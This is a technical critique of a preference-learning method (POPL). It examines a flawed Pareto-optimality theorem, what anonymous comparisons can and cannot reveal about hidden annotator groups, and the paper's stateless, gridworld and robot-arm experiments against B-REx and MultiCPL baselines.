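2. Suppose $\pi_z^*$ is not Pareto-optimal. Then another policy $\pi'$ does at least as well on every comparison, including those from group $z$.
3. That would make $\pi'$ the optimal policy for group $z$ instead of $\pi_z^*$, which is a contradiction.

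The paper's definition of Pareto-optimality is stricter than the ordinary one, which is a minor problem. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues call a policy Pareto-optimal relative to a set if it passes some comparison that no other policy in the set passes. In the worked example with four candidates, candidate 3 passes two comparisons, each of which some other candidate also passes, so it doesn't meet the definition even though no candidate dominates it.

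No policy can meet the definition when the set contains every possible policy. If a policy makes the preferred segment more probable than the other, a tiny change to its probabilities preserves that order, so infinitely many policies pass the same comparison. Theorem 1 is therefore false as stated. This looks like a slip, because the proof and the rest of the analysis rely on the ordinary notion.

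### Passing a group's comparisons is not the same as being best for the group

Step 3 is the serious problem. The policy $\pi'$ passes all of group $z$'s comparisons but may not be optimal for that group, because the comparisons may cover only a little of what the group cares about. The counterexamples below do not come from published work, but they are short enough to check by hand.

Suppose a robot can hand an object over on the right, in the middle or on the left. Right-handed people rank these right, middle, left, and left-handed people rank them left, middle, right. The data contain two comparisons. A right-handed person chose the right over the middle, and a left-handed person chose the left over the middle.

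| Policy | Chance of right | Chance of middle | Chance of left | Right over middle | Left over middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for right-handed people | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | pass | fail |
| Best for left-handed people | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | fail | pass |
| Both sides | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 | pass | pass |

The policies in the top two rows are optimal when reinforcement learning also rewards varied actions, with that reward set so that each option is twice as likely as the next. The both-sides policy dominates both. If all three are in the pool, lexicase selection always returns the both-sides policy.

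The both-sides policy is also worse for every group. Suppose each group values its favourite handover at 1, the middle at 0.5 and its least favourite at 0. Each group then gets an average of 0.71 from its own best policy but only 0.5 from the both-sides policy. Nobody asked the right-handed people about the left side, so the both-sides policy can use that side often and still satisfy all their comparisons.

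Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues explain the theorem by pointing out that each Pareto-optimal policy satisfies a set of mutually compatible comparisons. That set must also be maximal, meaning that no policy could satisfy all of it and another comparison as well. A group's comparisons are compatible, but they often don't form a maximal set, because a policy could satisfy all of them and some of other people's, including ones the group would reject if asked.

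The problem is worst when every segment appears in only one comparison, as when each prompt in a language-model dataset has one pair of replies and one label. Then no comparison contradicts any other, so a sufficiently flexible reward function can match every choice in the data, and it dominates every reward function that doesn't. A group's own reward function is then Pareto-optimal only if the group agrees with every choice.

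The theorem holds if two conditions are added. First, each group's optimal policy must pass all of the group's own comparisons. Second, those comparisons must settle every pair in the data, either directly or through a chain, as "right over middle" and "middle over left" together settle "right over left". Any policy that passes all the group's comparisons then ranks every pair as the group does. It therefore passes exactly the same comparisons as the group's optimal policy and can't dominate that policy.

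### When an optimal policy fails its own group's comparisons

Step 1 of the proof requires the optimal policy to pass its own group's comparisons, which does not always hold. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that always takes the best action is optimal. For right-handed people, this policy always hands the object over on the right, so the middle and the left each have probability zero. Because a tie counts as a fail, the policy fails the comparison "middle over left". A policy that chooses the right, middle and left with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 passes this comparison and every other comparison that the optimal policy passes. It therefore dominates the optimal policy, even though it hands the object over in the wrong place three times in seven.

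Hejna and colleagues reward policies for varying their actions, which removes these ties. In their setting, the optimal policy gives higher probability to the actions in segments with less regret. If annotators judge by regret and make no mistakes, their group's optimal policy therefore gives the preferred segment's actions the higher probability in every comparison they make.

If annotators judge by total reward, a good policy may fail some comparisons. In Knox and colleagues' example of two cars, an annotator who judges by total reward would choose the car that is about to crash. A good driving policy would fail that comparison because it is unlikely to take that car's actions.

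In their gridworld and robotics tests, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by construction. They train a policy for each group and label segments by how probable they are under that policy, so the policy passes its own group's comparisons whether or not it is optimal. This is a reasonable way to test the search, but it provides no evidence that human annotators choose this way.

Another difficulty is that a group is defined by how its members rank segments, and people with the same rankings may have different reward functions and therefore different optimal policies. Suppose two people judge by total reward. One values the right, middle and left at 10, 6 and 0, and the other values them at 10, 2 and 0, so they agree on every ranking. A robot can hand over in the middle reliably, or it can aim for the right and end up on the left half the time. Aiming for the right is worth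 5 on average to both people, so the first prefers the reliable handover, the second prefers the gamble, and no single policy is best for everyone in their group.

### Policies that are Pareto-optimal but suit nobody

Theorem 1 doesn't include the converse, that every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some group. A designer would like something close to the converse to hold, because otherwise finding a Pareto-optimal policy isn't evidence that anybody wants it. The converse fails most clearly when every group labels every pair, which is one of the cases the repaired theorem covers.

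Suppose right-handed and left-handed people rank three handovers in opposite orders, and each group compares all three pairs. For each pair, the data then contain two opposite comparisons, and any strict ranking agrees with exactly one of them. A different ranking can agree with a new comparison only by disagreeing with its opposite, so no ranking dominates another. All six possible rankings are Pareto-optimal, although people hold only two of them. With ten options, all 3,628,800 rankings would be Pareto-optimal, and people would still hold only two.

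Lexicase selection can't separate the rankings people hold from the others here, because each handover beats each of the others exactly once in the data. If all six rankings are in the pool, each receives a sixth of the selections, so two-thirds of the selections go to rankings that nobody holds.

A Pareto-optimal ranking can contradict a preference that everybody shares. Suppose one group ranks the handovers right, middle, left and the other ranks them left, right, middle, so both prefer the right to the middle. A candidate that ranks them middle, left, right passes "middle over left" and "left over right". To dominate it, another candidate would have to pass both of these comparisons and at least one more. It can't also pass "right over middle", because the three together form a cycle, and the remaining comparisons directly contradict the two it already passes. So nothing dominates the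 original candidate, even though it ranks the middle above the right and both groups prefer the opposite.

The selection probabilities are more encouraging in this example. Suppose the pool contains all six rankings and each group contributes one comparison of each pair. The recursion from La Cava and colleagues then gives the following probabilities.

| Ranking | Who holds it | Share of selections |
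|---|---|---|
| Right, middle, left | First group | 1/3 |
| Left, right, middle | Second group | 1/3 |
| Right, left, middle | Nobody | 1/4 |
| Middle, left, right | Nobody | 1/12 |
| Middle, right, left | Nobody | 0 |
| Left, middle, right | Nobody | 0 |

Selection favours the two real rankings more than Pareto-optimality alone would, because it uses the frequency of the comparisons. But a third of the places still go to rankings that nobody holds.

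### More objectives, more Pareto-optimal candidates

Dominance was rare with the 64 comparisons in the previous section's coin-toss example, and it generally becomes rarer as the number of objectives grows. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports this pattern for NK-landscapes, a family of artificial test problems. *Balancing Pareto Front exploration of Non-dominated Tournament Genetic Algorithm (B-NTGA)* (2024) cites figures showing that, for the same kind of problem, fewer than 5 per cent of solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 per cent with twenty.

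The same growth occurs with pass/fail comparisons. If coin tosses decide whether each of 1,000 candidates passes each comparison, about seven candidates are undominated on average with ten comparisons, about 400 with 20 and about 990 with 40. Real candidates' results are more alike than coin tosses, so the number of undominated candidates would rise more slowly, but preference datasets often contain thousands of comparisons.

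When there are many comparisons, we therefore learn little from knowing that a candidate is Pareto-optimal, and Theorem 1 doesn't explain why lexicase selection can still make progress.

### What anonymous comparisons can reveal

Some of these failures would affect any method that uses the same data. Suppose half of a population ranks the handovers right, middle, left and the other half ranks them left, middle, right. If each person makes one comparison and nobody makes mistakes, each option wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The same is true if half the population ranks them right, left, middle and the other half ranks them middle, left, right, so the data can't distinguish the two populations.

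No amount of anonymous data can distinguish these two populations. The difference matters even to a designer who wants a single compromise, because everyone's second choice is the middle in one population and the left in the other. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations* (Mao and Wu, 2020) uses the general form of this example, in which two equal groups with exactly opposite rankings of any number of items produce an even split on every pair.

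Noise in people's choices doesn't necessarily help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a proof for choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let $x$ be how much more one group values the first option than the second, and suppose an equally large group has exactly opposite values. Write $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ for the probability that somebody in the first group chooses the first option. The share of all choices that go to the first option is

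$$\tfrac12\sigma(x) + \tfrac12\sigma(-x) = \tfrac12$$

whatever $x$ is. Two passionately opposed groups produce the same frequencies as a population of people who don't care.

The same algebra extends to groups of unequal size. If 70 per cent of people hold one set of values and 30 per cent hold the opposite, then

$$0.7\,\sigma(x) + 0.3\,\sigma(-x) = 0.4\,\sigma(x) + 0.6\cdot\tfrac12$$

so a population in which 40 per cent hold the first set of values and 60 per cent have no preference at all would give identical data. A designer who saw only these data could not tell whether there was a minority to serve.

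*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out the full range of possibilities for a single pair without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. It distinguishes lasting disagreement between people from randomness in each person's answers and from choices the interface forced on people with no preference. The table applies the paper's model to a pair on which the right-hand side wins 70 per cent of the time. The model assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either side.

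| Population | Share of choices for the right | How often two people disagree | How often one person, asked twice, gives different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the right 70% of the time | 70% | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick the right, 30% always pick the left | 70% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick the right, 60% have no preference | 70% | 42% | 30% |

Anonymous data provide only the first two columns of percentages, which are the same in every row. But each population calls for a different response, so a designer might average out the noise in the first, offer separate policies in the second, and ask further questions in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based only on the anonymous data is wrong at least half the time in at least one of two such populations.

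*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons don't determine even the average reward across people, a result that Siththaranjan and colleagues had also observed. The average matters because it is the best target for a designer who has to train one policy for everyone. But according to the paper's abstract, full feedback from every type of user is enough to learn the best single policy.

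*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that single comparisons are almost always enough to recover two groups, provided that both follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are at least five options. Counting the unknowns shows why this is plausible. With five options there are nine unknowns: four scores for each group, measured relative to the first option, and the relative size of the groups. The data supply ten frequencies, one for each pair of options. With four options there are seven unknowns and only six frequencies.

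Counting equations and unknowns doesn't rule out multiple solutions, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that there is normally only one. Randomly chosen group scores would almost never produce an exception. Groups with exactly opposite values do, but real groups are unlikely to be so perfectly opposed.

This improves the outlook for anonymous data, but the result is hard to use. It assumes that there are exactly two groups, that people's mistakes follow the formula, and that the designer knows each frequency exactly. When the groups are nearly opposite, very small errors in the frequencies could lead to the wrong answer. The proof also depends on the particular pattern of noise, whereas Theorem 1 assumes no noise. POPL's strict pass/fail rule doesn't use that pattern, so the result doesn't support the method as it stands.

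### Asking people to choose among three options

Asking each person to choose a favourite from three options gives more information. Suppose right-handed people value the right, middle and left options at 1, 0 and −1, and left-handed people have the opposite values. Under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, right-handed people choose the three options 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. An even mix of the two groups chooses them 38, 24 and 38 per cent of the time, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. If everyone ranked the left option second instead, it would get the 24 per cent.

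Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from economics, proved by Fox and others in 2012, to show that one such choice per person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of values in a population. The theorem requires several assumptions:

- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer already knows, such as relevance and style.
- Choices follow the three-way Bradley-Terry formula.
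- The features of the options vary enough to separate different kinds of people.
- The options people see have nothing to do with their values.
- Extreme weights are not too common.

It also assumes an unlimited number of people. Without assumptions of this kind, three-way comparisons may not be enough. Mao and Wu proved that even complete rankings of every set of three options can fail to identify two groups when there are four or more options and no noise.

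For example, suppose a question has two correct replies and two wrong ones, with one short and one long reply in each pair. Everyone prefers correct replies to wrong ones. In one population, half the people prefer the shorter reply in both pairs and half prefer the longer one. In another, half prefer correct replies to be short and wrong replies to be long, and the other half prefer the reverse. Any three replies include both members of only one pair, so no ranking of three shows whether someone who prefers the short correct reply also prefers the short wrong one. The two populations therefore produce the same mix of rankings on every set of three.

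If each person's reward is a weighted sum of correctness and length, the second population is impossible, because a person's weight on length must be the same for correct and wrong replies. This assumption links a person's preferences about correct replies to their preferences about wrong ones, which the data do not. It is plausible in this example, but it requires a designer to know which features matter before learning what people want.

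Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between phrases. With two options per choice, their mixture-model method predicted the preferences of the opposed personalities with 52 and 55 per cent accuracy, about the same as a single model fitted to everybody (53 and 51 per cent). With three options, accuracy was 58 per cent for both. The third option helped here, as the theory predicts, but accuracy remained far below the 76 and 77 per cent reached by separate models trained on a large amount of data with the true labels. For the third personality, accuracy was slightly lower with three options than with two.

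### Linking several comparisons to one person

A more direct way is to record which comparisons came from the same person. Mao and Wu describe how this works for two groups. Each person answers two questions, one about a pair on which the groups disagree, such as right against left, and one about another pair. The first answer shows whether the person is right-handed or left-handed, so the second answers can be sorted by group. Repeating this with different second questions gives both full rankings, although no one answers more than two questions.

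The number of linked comparisons each person has to make grows slowly with the number of groups. For $k$ groups whose members never make mistakes, Mao and Wu proved that

$$m = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 1$$

linked comparisons are sufficient and that fewer can fail. Two or three groups need two linked comparisons, four to seven groups need three, and eight to fifteen need four. Their model assumes that the designer can choose which pairs to ask about and learns the exact frequency of each combination of answers.

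Asking each person the same question twice has a more limited use. In the 70 per cent example, two people disagree 42 per cent of the time in every population, but the rate at which people contradict themselves differs. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two rates is exactly half of what they call persistent disagreement. This is the variance across people of their average answers, with one option counted as +1 and the other as −1. A gap of zero means that all the disagreement comes from noise. This assumes that people answer afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answer, noise will look like persistent disagreement. The method also measures disagreement on one pair at a time, so it doesn't show whether the same people disagree with the majority on different questions.

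Learning an individual's values in full takes much more data. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of varied comparisons each person has to make grows with the number of weights in the reward function, which is impractical for a large model.

Records of this kind would solve much of the problem, even if they contained only an anonymous number for each annotator, but POPL does not use them to build its set.

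### Limiting what the candidates can represent

The remaining possibility is to restrict the candidates so that they can't blend the preferences of different groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues have something like this in mind when they define contradictory comparisons. Under a given form of regularisation, two comparisons are contradictory if any policy that passes both is less likely than a policy that passes only one. Without a penalty for complexity, a policy that passes both is always more likely. They argue that if passing both would incur a much larger penalty, the comparisons probably came from people with different hidden contexts.

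The first counterexample shows how restricting the candidate reward functions can help. Suppose a handover's position is scored as 1 for the right, 0 for the middle and −1 for the left, and every candidate reward function is this score multiplied by a weight. A positive weight gives the ranking right, middle, left, and a negative weight gives the reverse, so no candidate can put both sides above the middle. Both groups' rankings are now Pareto-optimal, and the rankings that nobody holds are excluded.

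The restriction works only because it happens to fit the two groups. If the candidates could also use the distance from the middle, a reward for distance would rank both sides highest and dominate both groups again. If somebody wanted the object on either side because a tray was blocking the middle, the original restriction would exclude that person's preferences. The candidates have to be flexible enough to represent every real group but not mixtures of groups, and anonymous data don't show how much flexibility that is.

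A penalty for complexity has the same weakness. It separates groups correctly if each person's preferences are simple and combinations of different people's preferences are complicated. But one person may want short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones. A strong penalty could split that person into two groups, while a weak penalty could allow one candidate to represent two groups even though members of both would object to it.

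Theorem 1 covers all possible policies, so it includes none of these restrictions. The repaired version extends to a restricted family of candidates if the group's optimal policy belongs to the family and passes all the group's comparisons, and if every other member that passes them ranks the remaining pairs in the data as the group would. A narrower family makes the last condition easier to meet with few comparisons, but is more likely to leave out the group's optimal policy.

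POPL's main restriction comes from freezing the earlier layers and changing only the last one, and it may not be very tight. A reward function with $d$ adjustable weights can satisfy any $d$ comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others), whether the comparisons came from one person or many. A last layer with thousands of weights could therefore satisfy thousands of comparisons from different groups at once.

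The search may never find such a reward function, because it relies on random changes and works poorly with many weights. The groups' own reward functions could then survive in the population even though a better-scoring blend exists. A stronger search, such as one that uses gradients, might find the blend and eliminate the groups' own reward functions.

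## A stateless test with known preferences

The case for POPL depends on experiments because the theory doesn't guarantee that it will find each group's preferences. In the simplest experiment, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues reuse a task with a known answer, taken from the paper that introduced DPL. The task is stateless, meaning that people compare single options rather than sequences of actions.

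Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. There are two hidden groups, $z=0$ and $z=1$, and each comparison is equally likely to come from either. The value of an option is

$$u(a,z) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a < 0.8 \\ 2az & \text{if } a \ge 0.8 \end{cases}$$

Group 1 always prefers the larger number. Group 0 also prefers the larger number below 0.8, but it values every option from 0.8 upwards at zero. The groups therefore rank the lower four-fifths of the options the same way, but disagree about whether the top fifth, the disputed options, are the best or the worst.

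### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed the task to show what happens when a single reward function is fitted to data from both groups. They proved that the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of winning a comparison. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons with $b$ that $a$ wins, counting ties as half, then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

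where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options. In elections, the same rule gives a candidate one point from each voter for every rival the voter ranks lower.

The proof rests on a property of the best Bradley-Terry fit. Write $\hat u(a)$ for the fitted score of option $a$. At the best fit, every option satisfies

$$\sum_{b} \frac{e^{\hat u(a)}}{e^{\hat u(a)}+e^{\hat u(b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it is compared once with every option, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets on average. The predicted number rises with the option's score, so of two options, the one with more actual wins must have the higher score. This assumes the designer has unlimited data, compares every pair equally often, and uses a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

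Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an option's Borda score is the share of options it beats in each person's ranking, averaged across people. This makes the scores easy to calculate when the options are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Option | Value to group 0 | Value to group 1 | Mean value | Share beaten in group 0 | Share beaten in group 1 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
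| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

For group 0, option 0.7 beats every option below it and the whole disputed fifth, while 0.9 only ties with the other disputed options. The fitted reward therefore ranks 0.7 above 0.9, although 0.9 has the higher mean value. Group 1 values 0.9 at 1.8, but 0.9 would win the same comparisons if group 1 valued every disputed option half as much.

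The Borda score is $a + 0.1$ below 0.8 and $a/2 + 0.05$ from 0.8 upwards. The highest-scoring options are therefore just under 0.8, and the disputed options, from 0.8 upwards, score the same as those between 0.35 and 0.45. Group 1 ranks the disputed options highest and group 0 ranks them lowest, so the fitted ranking is wrong for both. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, the fitted reward closely followed the Borda count. DPL gave the disputed options a wide spread of scores, which correctly marked them as contentious.

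The ranking also depends on which other options people compare. When people compare 0.7 with 0.9, each wins half the time, so comparisons with other options decide their order. The order would reverse if all the other options lay between 0.7 and 0.8, because 0.7 would lose to every one of them while 0.9 would still win half of its comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60 per cent of people are right-handed and rank four handovers, from best to worst, as right, near middle, far middle and left. Left-handed people swap the two ends. If everyone is honest, the near middle wins with an average of 2.0 points, ahead of 1.8 for the right side. If the right-handed people pretend to prefer the far middle to the near middle, the near middle drops to 1.4 and the far middle rises to 1.6, so the right side wins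 with 1.8.

### Sampling many reward functions

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared POPL with Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx), which produces many reward functions instead of one. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, proposed B-REx as a way to measure how uncertain a learned reward is. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function before seeing any comparisons, and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded choices under that function:

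$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r)\prod_{(i,j)} \frac{e^{\beta r(\sigma_i)}}{e^{\beta r(\sigma_i)}+e^{\beta r(\sigma_j)}}$$

Here the annotator preferred $\sigma_i$ to $\sigma_j$ in each pair. The result is called the posterior. There are too many possible reward functions to calculate it for all of them, so B-REx draws samples with a Markov chain, a random walk in which each step depends only on the current position:

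1. Start with random weights in the last layer of a network.
2. Add Gaussian noise to propose new weights nearby.
3. Move to the new weights if they have a higher posterior probability. If they have a lower one, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
4. Record the current weights and return to step 2.

If the walk runs long enough, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Because only the last layer changes, Brown and colleagues could draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, using 66 comparisons from an Atari game.

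The spread of the samples is useful when the data leave one person's values uncertain. In the game *Beam Rider*, Brown and colleagues tested a policy that did nothing and scored zero. Its average predicted score of 102.5 was the highest of the five policies they compared, but the 5th percentile of its predicted scores was −1,557, which showed that the average was unreliable.

Disagreement between people is a different problem, because the formula uses the same $r$ for every comparison and each sampled reward function therefore has to account for everybody's choices. Its probability is also a product over all the comparisons, so small advantages compound. If one group's reward function has an average penalty 0.01 lower than the other's, it is about 800 million times more probable after 2,048 comparisons. Nearly all the samples can therefore fall near one group's reward function, even when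 the groups are equal in size.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues attribute B-REx's concentration on group 1 in their test to the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the formula alone doesn't explain why the samples would favour that group. The table compares three reward functions that equal $a$ below 0.8 and treat the disputed options differently. It gives each function's average penalty on comparisons between a disputed and an undisputed option, with $\beta = 10$ as in their test.

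| Scores of the disputed options | Whose ranking it matches | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to rise with $a$ | Group 1 | 2.5 |
| All 0 | Group 0 | 2.1 |
| All 0.4 | Neither group | 1.2 |

The compromise does best because the choices on these pairs are evenly split, and the formula penalises a large gap in either direction. If the sampler could reach every reward function, its samples would therefore gather near the Borda ranking. The concentration on group 1 probably also reflects the network or the random walk. For example, a steady rise may be easier for the network to represent than a sudden drop at 0.8, and 10,000 small steps may not have been enough to explore the alternatives. Brown and colleagues warn that their guarantees depend on good features, a walk that explores quickly, and accurate comparisons.

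A sampler could also model several groups explicitly. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) models people's answers as a mixture of several reward functions, and estimates the functions and their unknown shares together. People rank several options because pairwise comparisons can be insufficient to identify the groups, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues cite this mixture method, but on the stateless task they compare POPL only with B-REx. Comparing it with a mixture model would have been a stronger test of whether POPL's kind of search is needed.

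### What the two methods found

For each comparison, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues picked a group at random to judge both options. The learning methods received only the result of the comparison. Both methods adjusted the last layer of a randomly initialised network, so no earlier training could have steered them towards one group. POPL used a population of 100 for 100 generations, and B-REx took 10,000 steps, so each method evaluated about 10,000 candidates.

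The experimenters then chose one reward function for each group from each method's output. They based each choice on comparisons from that group alone, equal in number to 2 per cent of the training set.

POPL's set contained a good match for each group. The reward function chosen for group 1 kept rising after 0.8, and the one chosen for group 0 dropped. B-REx matched group 1, but the function chosen for group 0 didn't put all the disputed options below the undisputed ones. The 2024 version of the paper also shows every reward function each method produced. POPL's functions agreed up to 0.8, after which some rose and others fell, while B-REx's concentrated on a single group.

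The experiment reports its results as plots, without error rates. A useful measure would be the share of pairs, excluding ties, that a reward function ranks as the group would. A function that always rises ranks 100 per cent of pairs correctly for group 1 and 67 per cent for group 0. The single Borda ranking gets 84 per cent for group 1 and 83 per cent for group 0. The plots suggest that POPL's chosen functions would score close to 100 per cent for both groups. That would be a clear improvement on a single fitted reward, but the experiment didn't include one as a baseline.

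### Why this is an easy case

Lexicase selection can easily separate the groups in this task. Suppose the pool has a candidate for every position in the ranking that the disputed options could take as a block, and that all the candidates rank the undisputed options correctly. A group 1 choice of 0.9 over 0.5 removes every candidate that puts the disputed options below 0.5, and a group 0 choice of 0.5 over 0.9 removes every candidate that puts them above 0.5. Filtering continues until one candidate remains.

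With equal groups, each cut is equally likely to remove the candidates on either side. After all the cuts, about 20 per cent of selections go to candidates that place the block in the top tenth of positions, about 20 per cent to those that place it in the bottom tenth, and only about 6 per cent to those that place it in the middle tenth. Selection therefore favours the two real rankings, but most selections still go to candidates that place the block somewhere in between, where neither group ranks it. These extra candidates do little harm when the designer has enough comparisons to pick the right one.

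The options also lie on a line, which makes it hard for one reward function to blend the groups. To satisfy group 1 on 0.85 and group 0 on 0.86, a function would have to change sharply over a small distance. As the data fill in more of the line, a blend would need more of these jumps. Language-model replies have no simple ordering like this, so success on this test doesn't show that POPL can avoid blends when it is applied to language models.

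Equal group sizes also make it easy for each group's candidate to survive. The earlier estimate suggested that, with the same population and number of generations, a group with 2 per cent of the data would almost certainly lose its candidate. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues didn't vary the group sizes in this test, so we can't tell from it whether POPL would protect a minority.

They also did not add mistaken choices, which POPL treats like a small group's preferences. The only randomness in the task comes from ties between disputed options for group 0. If a coin toss settles those ties, it decides about 2 per cent of all comparisons.

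The task also has only one dispute, so once the search has found that some people like the disputed options and others don't, it has found both groups. With more disputes and more groups, it would have to work out which opinions belong together, which anonymous comparisons can fail to reveal. The task therefore barely tests POPL's main claimed advantage over DPL, which is that each member of POPL's set keeps a person's opinions together.

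Finally, the experimenters had plenty of comparisons for choosing a reward function, and they knew which group had supplied them. If the training set contained 2,048 comparisons, the batch size they report, 2 per cent of it would be about 41. Around 13 of those would pair a disputed option with an undisputed one, more than enough to tell the groups apart. A new user who made only three random comparisons would have a 31 per cent chance of seeing no such pair.

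## Gridworld and robotics tests

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues argue for learning whole policies because one person's preferences affect many steps of behaviour. The stateless task couldn't test this, since each option was a single choice. They therefore ran two more experiments in which an agent acts over many steps, one in a gridworld and one with a simulated robot arm. Each experiment has two artificial groups. In both, POPL searches for policies directly instead of learning reward functions. They compare it with MultiCPL, which produces a set of policies by repeatedly running Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), a method from Hejna and colleagues.

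### Fitting a policy to comparisons

Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the bonus that CPL gives a policy for keeping its actions varied. With $Q^*$ and $V^*$ as defined earlier but now including the bonus, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}}, \qquad V^*(s) = \alpha\log\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}$$

Taking the logarithm of the policy and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives

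$$\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is the regret of one step with its sign reversed. Hejna and colleagues therefore put the policy's own log-probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula where the value of a segment would go:

$$P_\pi(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{\,\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}}{e^{\,\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)} + e^{\,\alpha\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}}$$

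Here $\sigma^+$ is the segment the annotator preferred, $\sigma^-$ is the other one, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that gives later steps less weight. Training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of $-\log P_\pi$ over the comparisons. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training an image classifier, and it avoids the computation needed to run reinforcement learning on a fitted reward.

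Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to the two actions in the preferred segment, and 0.2 and 0.5 to the two in the other segment. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, each exponential is the product of its segment's action probabilities, which gives 0.2 and 0.1. The predicted chance of the annotator's choice is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.1)$, or 0.67, and the penalty is 0.41.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* uses a variant of CPL that replaces $\log\pi$ with $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy. An action then counts as good if the new policy takes it more often than the reference policy. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way to train language models, is a special case of CPL in which the two segments being compared each have one step and start from the same state. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose CPL because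 their tasks have longer segments.

CPL and POPL's pass rule use the same quantities. Without discounting, a policy passes a comparison exactly when $P_\pi$ is above one half. When comparisons conflict, CPL pushes a single policy towards a compromise, whereas lexicase selection can select some policies that match one group's preferences and others that match the other group's. If the annotators in the example split evenly between the two segments, the average CPL penalty is 0.75, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the policy makes both segments equally probable.

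MultiCPL is a baseline that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe as naive. It trains one network to imitate recorded behaviour, then runs CPL on the network's last layer many times and keeps all the resulting policies.

### Two doors to one goal

The gridworld is built with Minigrid, a software package for making small worlds of square tiles. The agent has to reach a green tile as fast as possible and can go through a top door or a bottom door. One group of simulated annotators prefers the top door and the other prefers the bottom one.

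Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning, saved copies at different stages of training, and recorded the copies' behaviour, so the segments to be compared include both clumsy and good behaviour. The labels came from a well-trained policy for each group, with the group's vote going to whichever segment its policy was more likely to produce. For example, if the top-door group's policy turns towards the top door with probability 0.95 and towards the bottom door with probability 0.05, and two segments are otherwise equally probable, the one through the top door is 19 times as probable and gets that group's vote.

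Regret-based labels don't always reveal a person's group, because regret ignores how the agent reached the first state of a segment. Once the agent is through the bottom door, both groups may agree that it should take the quickest route to the goal. Only segments that include the choice of door are sure to distinguish the groups. The labels are also least reliable near the door a group dislikes, because a policy that always uses the other door gets little training there.

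Both methods started from the same behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict the action the recorded agent took in each state. The network's input was the part of the grid visible to the agent. Its final layer connected 128 nodes to seven possible actions, so each method had about 900 weights to adjust. After behaviour cloning, the two methods used quite different settings.

| | POPL | MultiCPL |
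|---|---|---|
| How the last layer changes | Selection and random noise | Gradient descent on the CPL penalty |
| Length of the search | 1,000 generations | 500 separate runs of 20 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Comparisons | 640 drawn every 10 generations, 64 used at each step | Drawn from the same pooled data |

The experimenters gave each method roughly the same total running time on the same hardware. They then used their knowledge of the groups to pick the ten best policies for each group from each method's output.

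POPL's set contained policies for both groups. The ten chosen for one group went through the top door and the ten chosen for the other went through the bottom door. MultiCPL's set had no good policy for group 1, and the policies chosen for that group followed group 2's preference. In the 2024 version of the paper, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues note that MultiCPL produced as many policies as POPL, so the size of the set doesn't explain the difference.

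An even mix of labels doesn't explain it either, since that should move each MultiCPL policy towards using both doors. The cloned policy may have used one door more often because the saved agents did, and 20 steps of CPL may not have corrected this. If so, MultiCPL failed partly because of the policy it started from.

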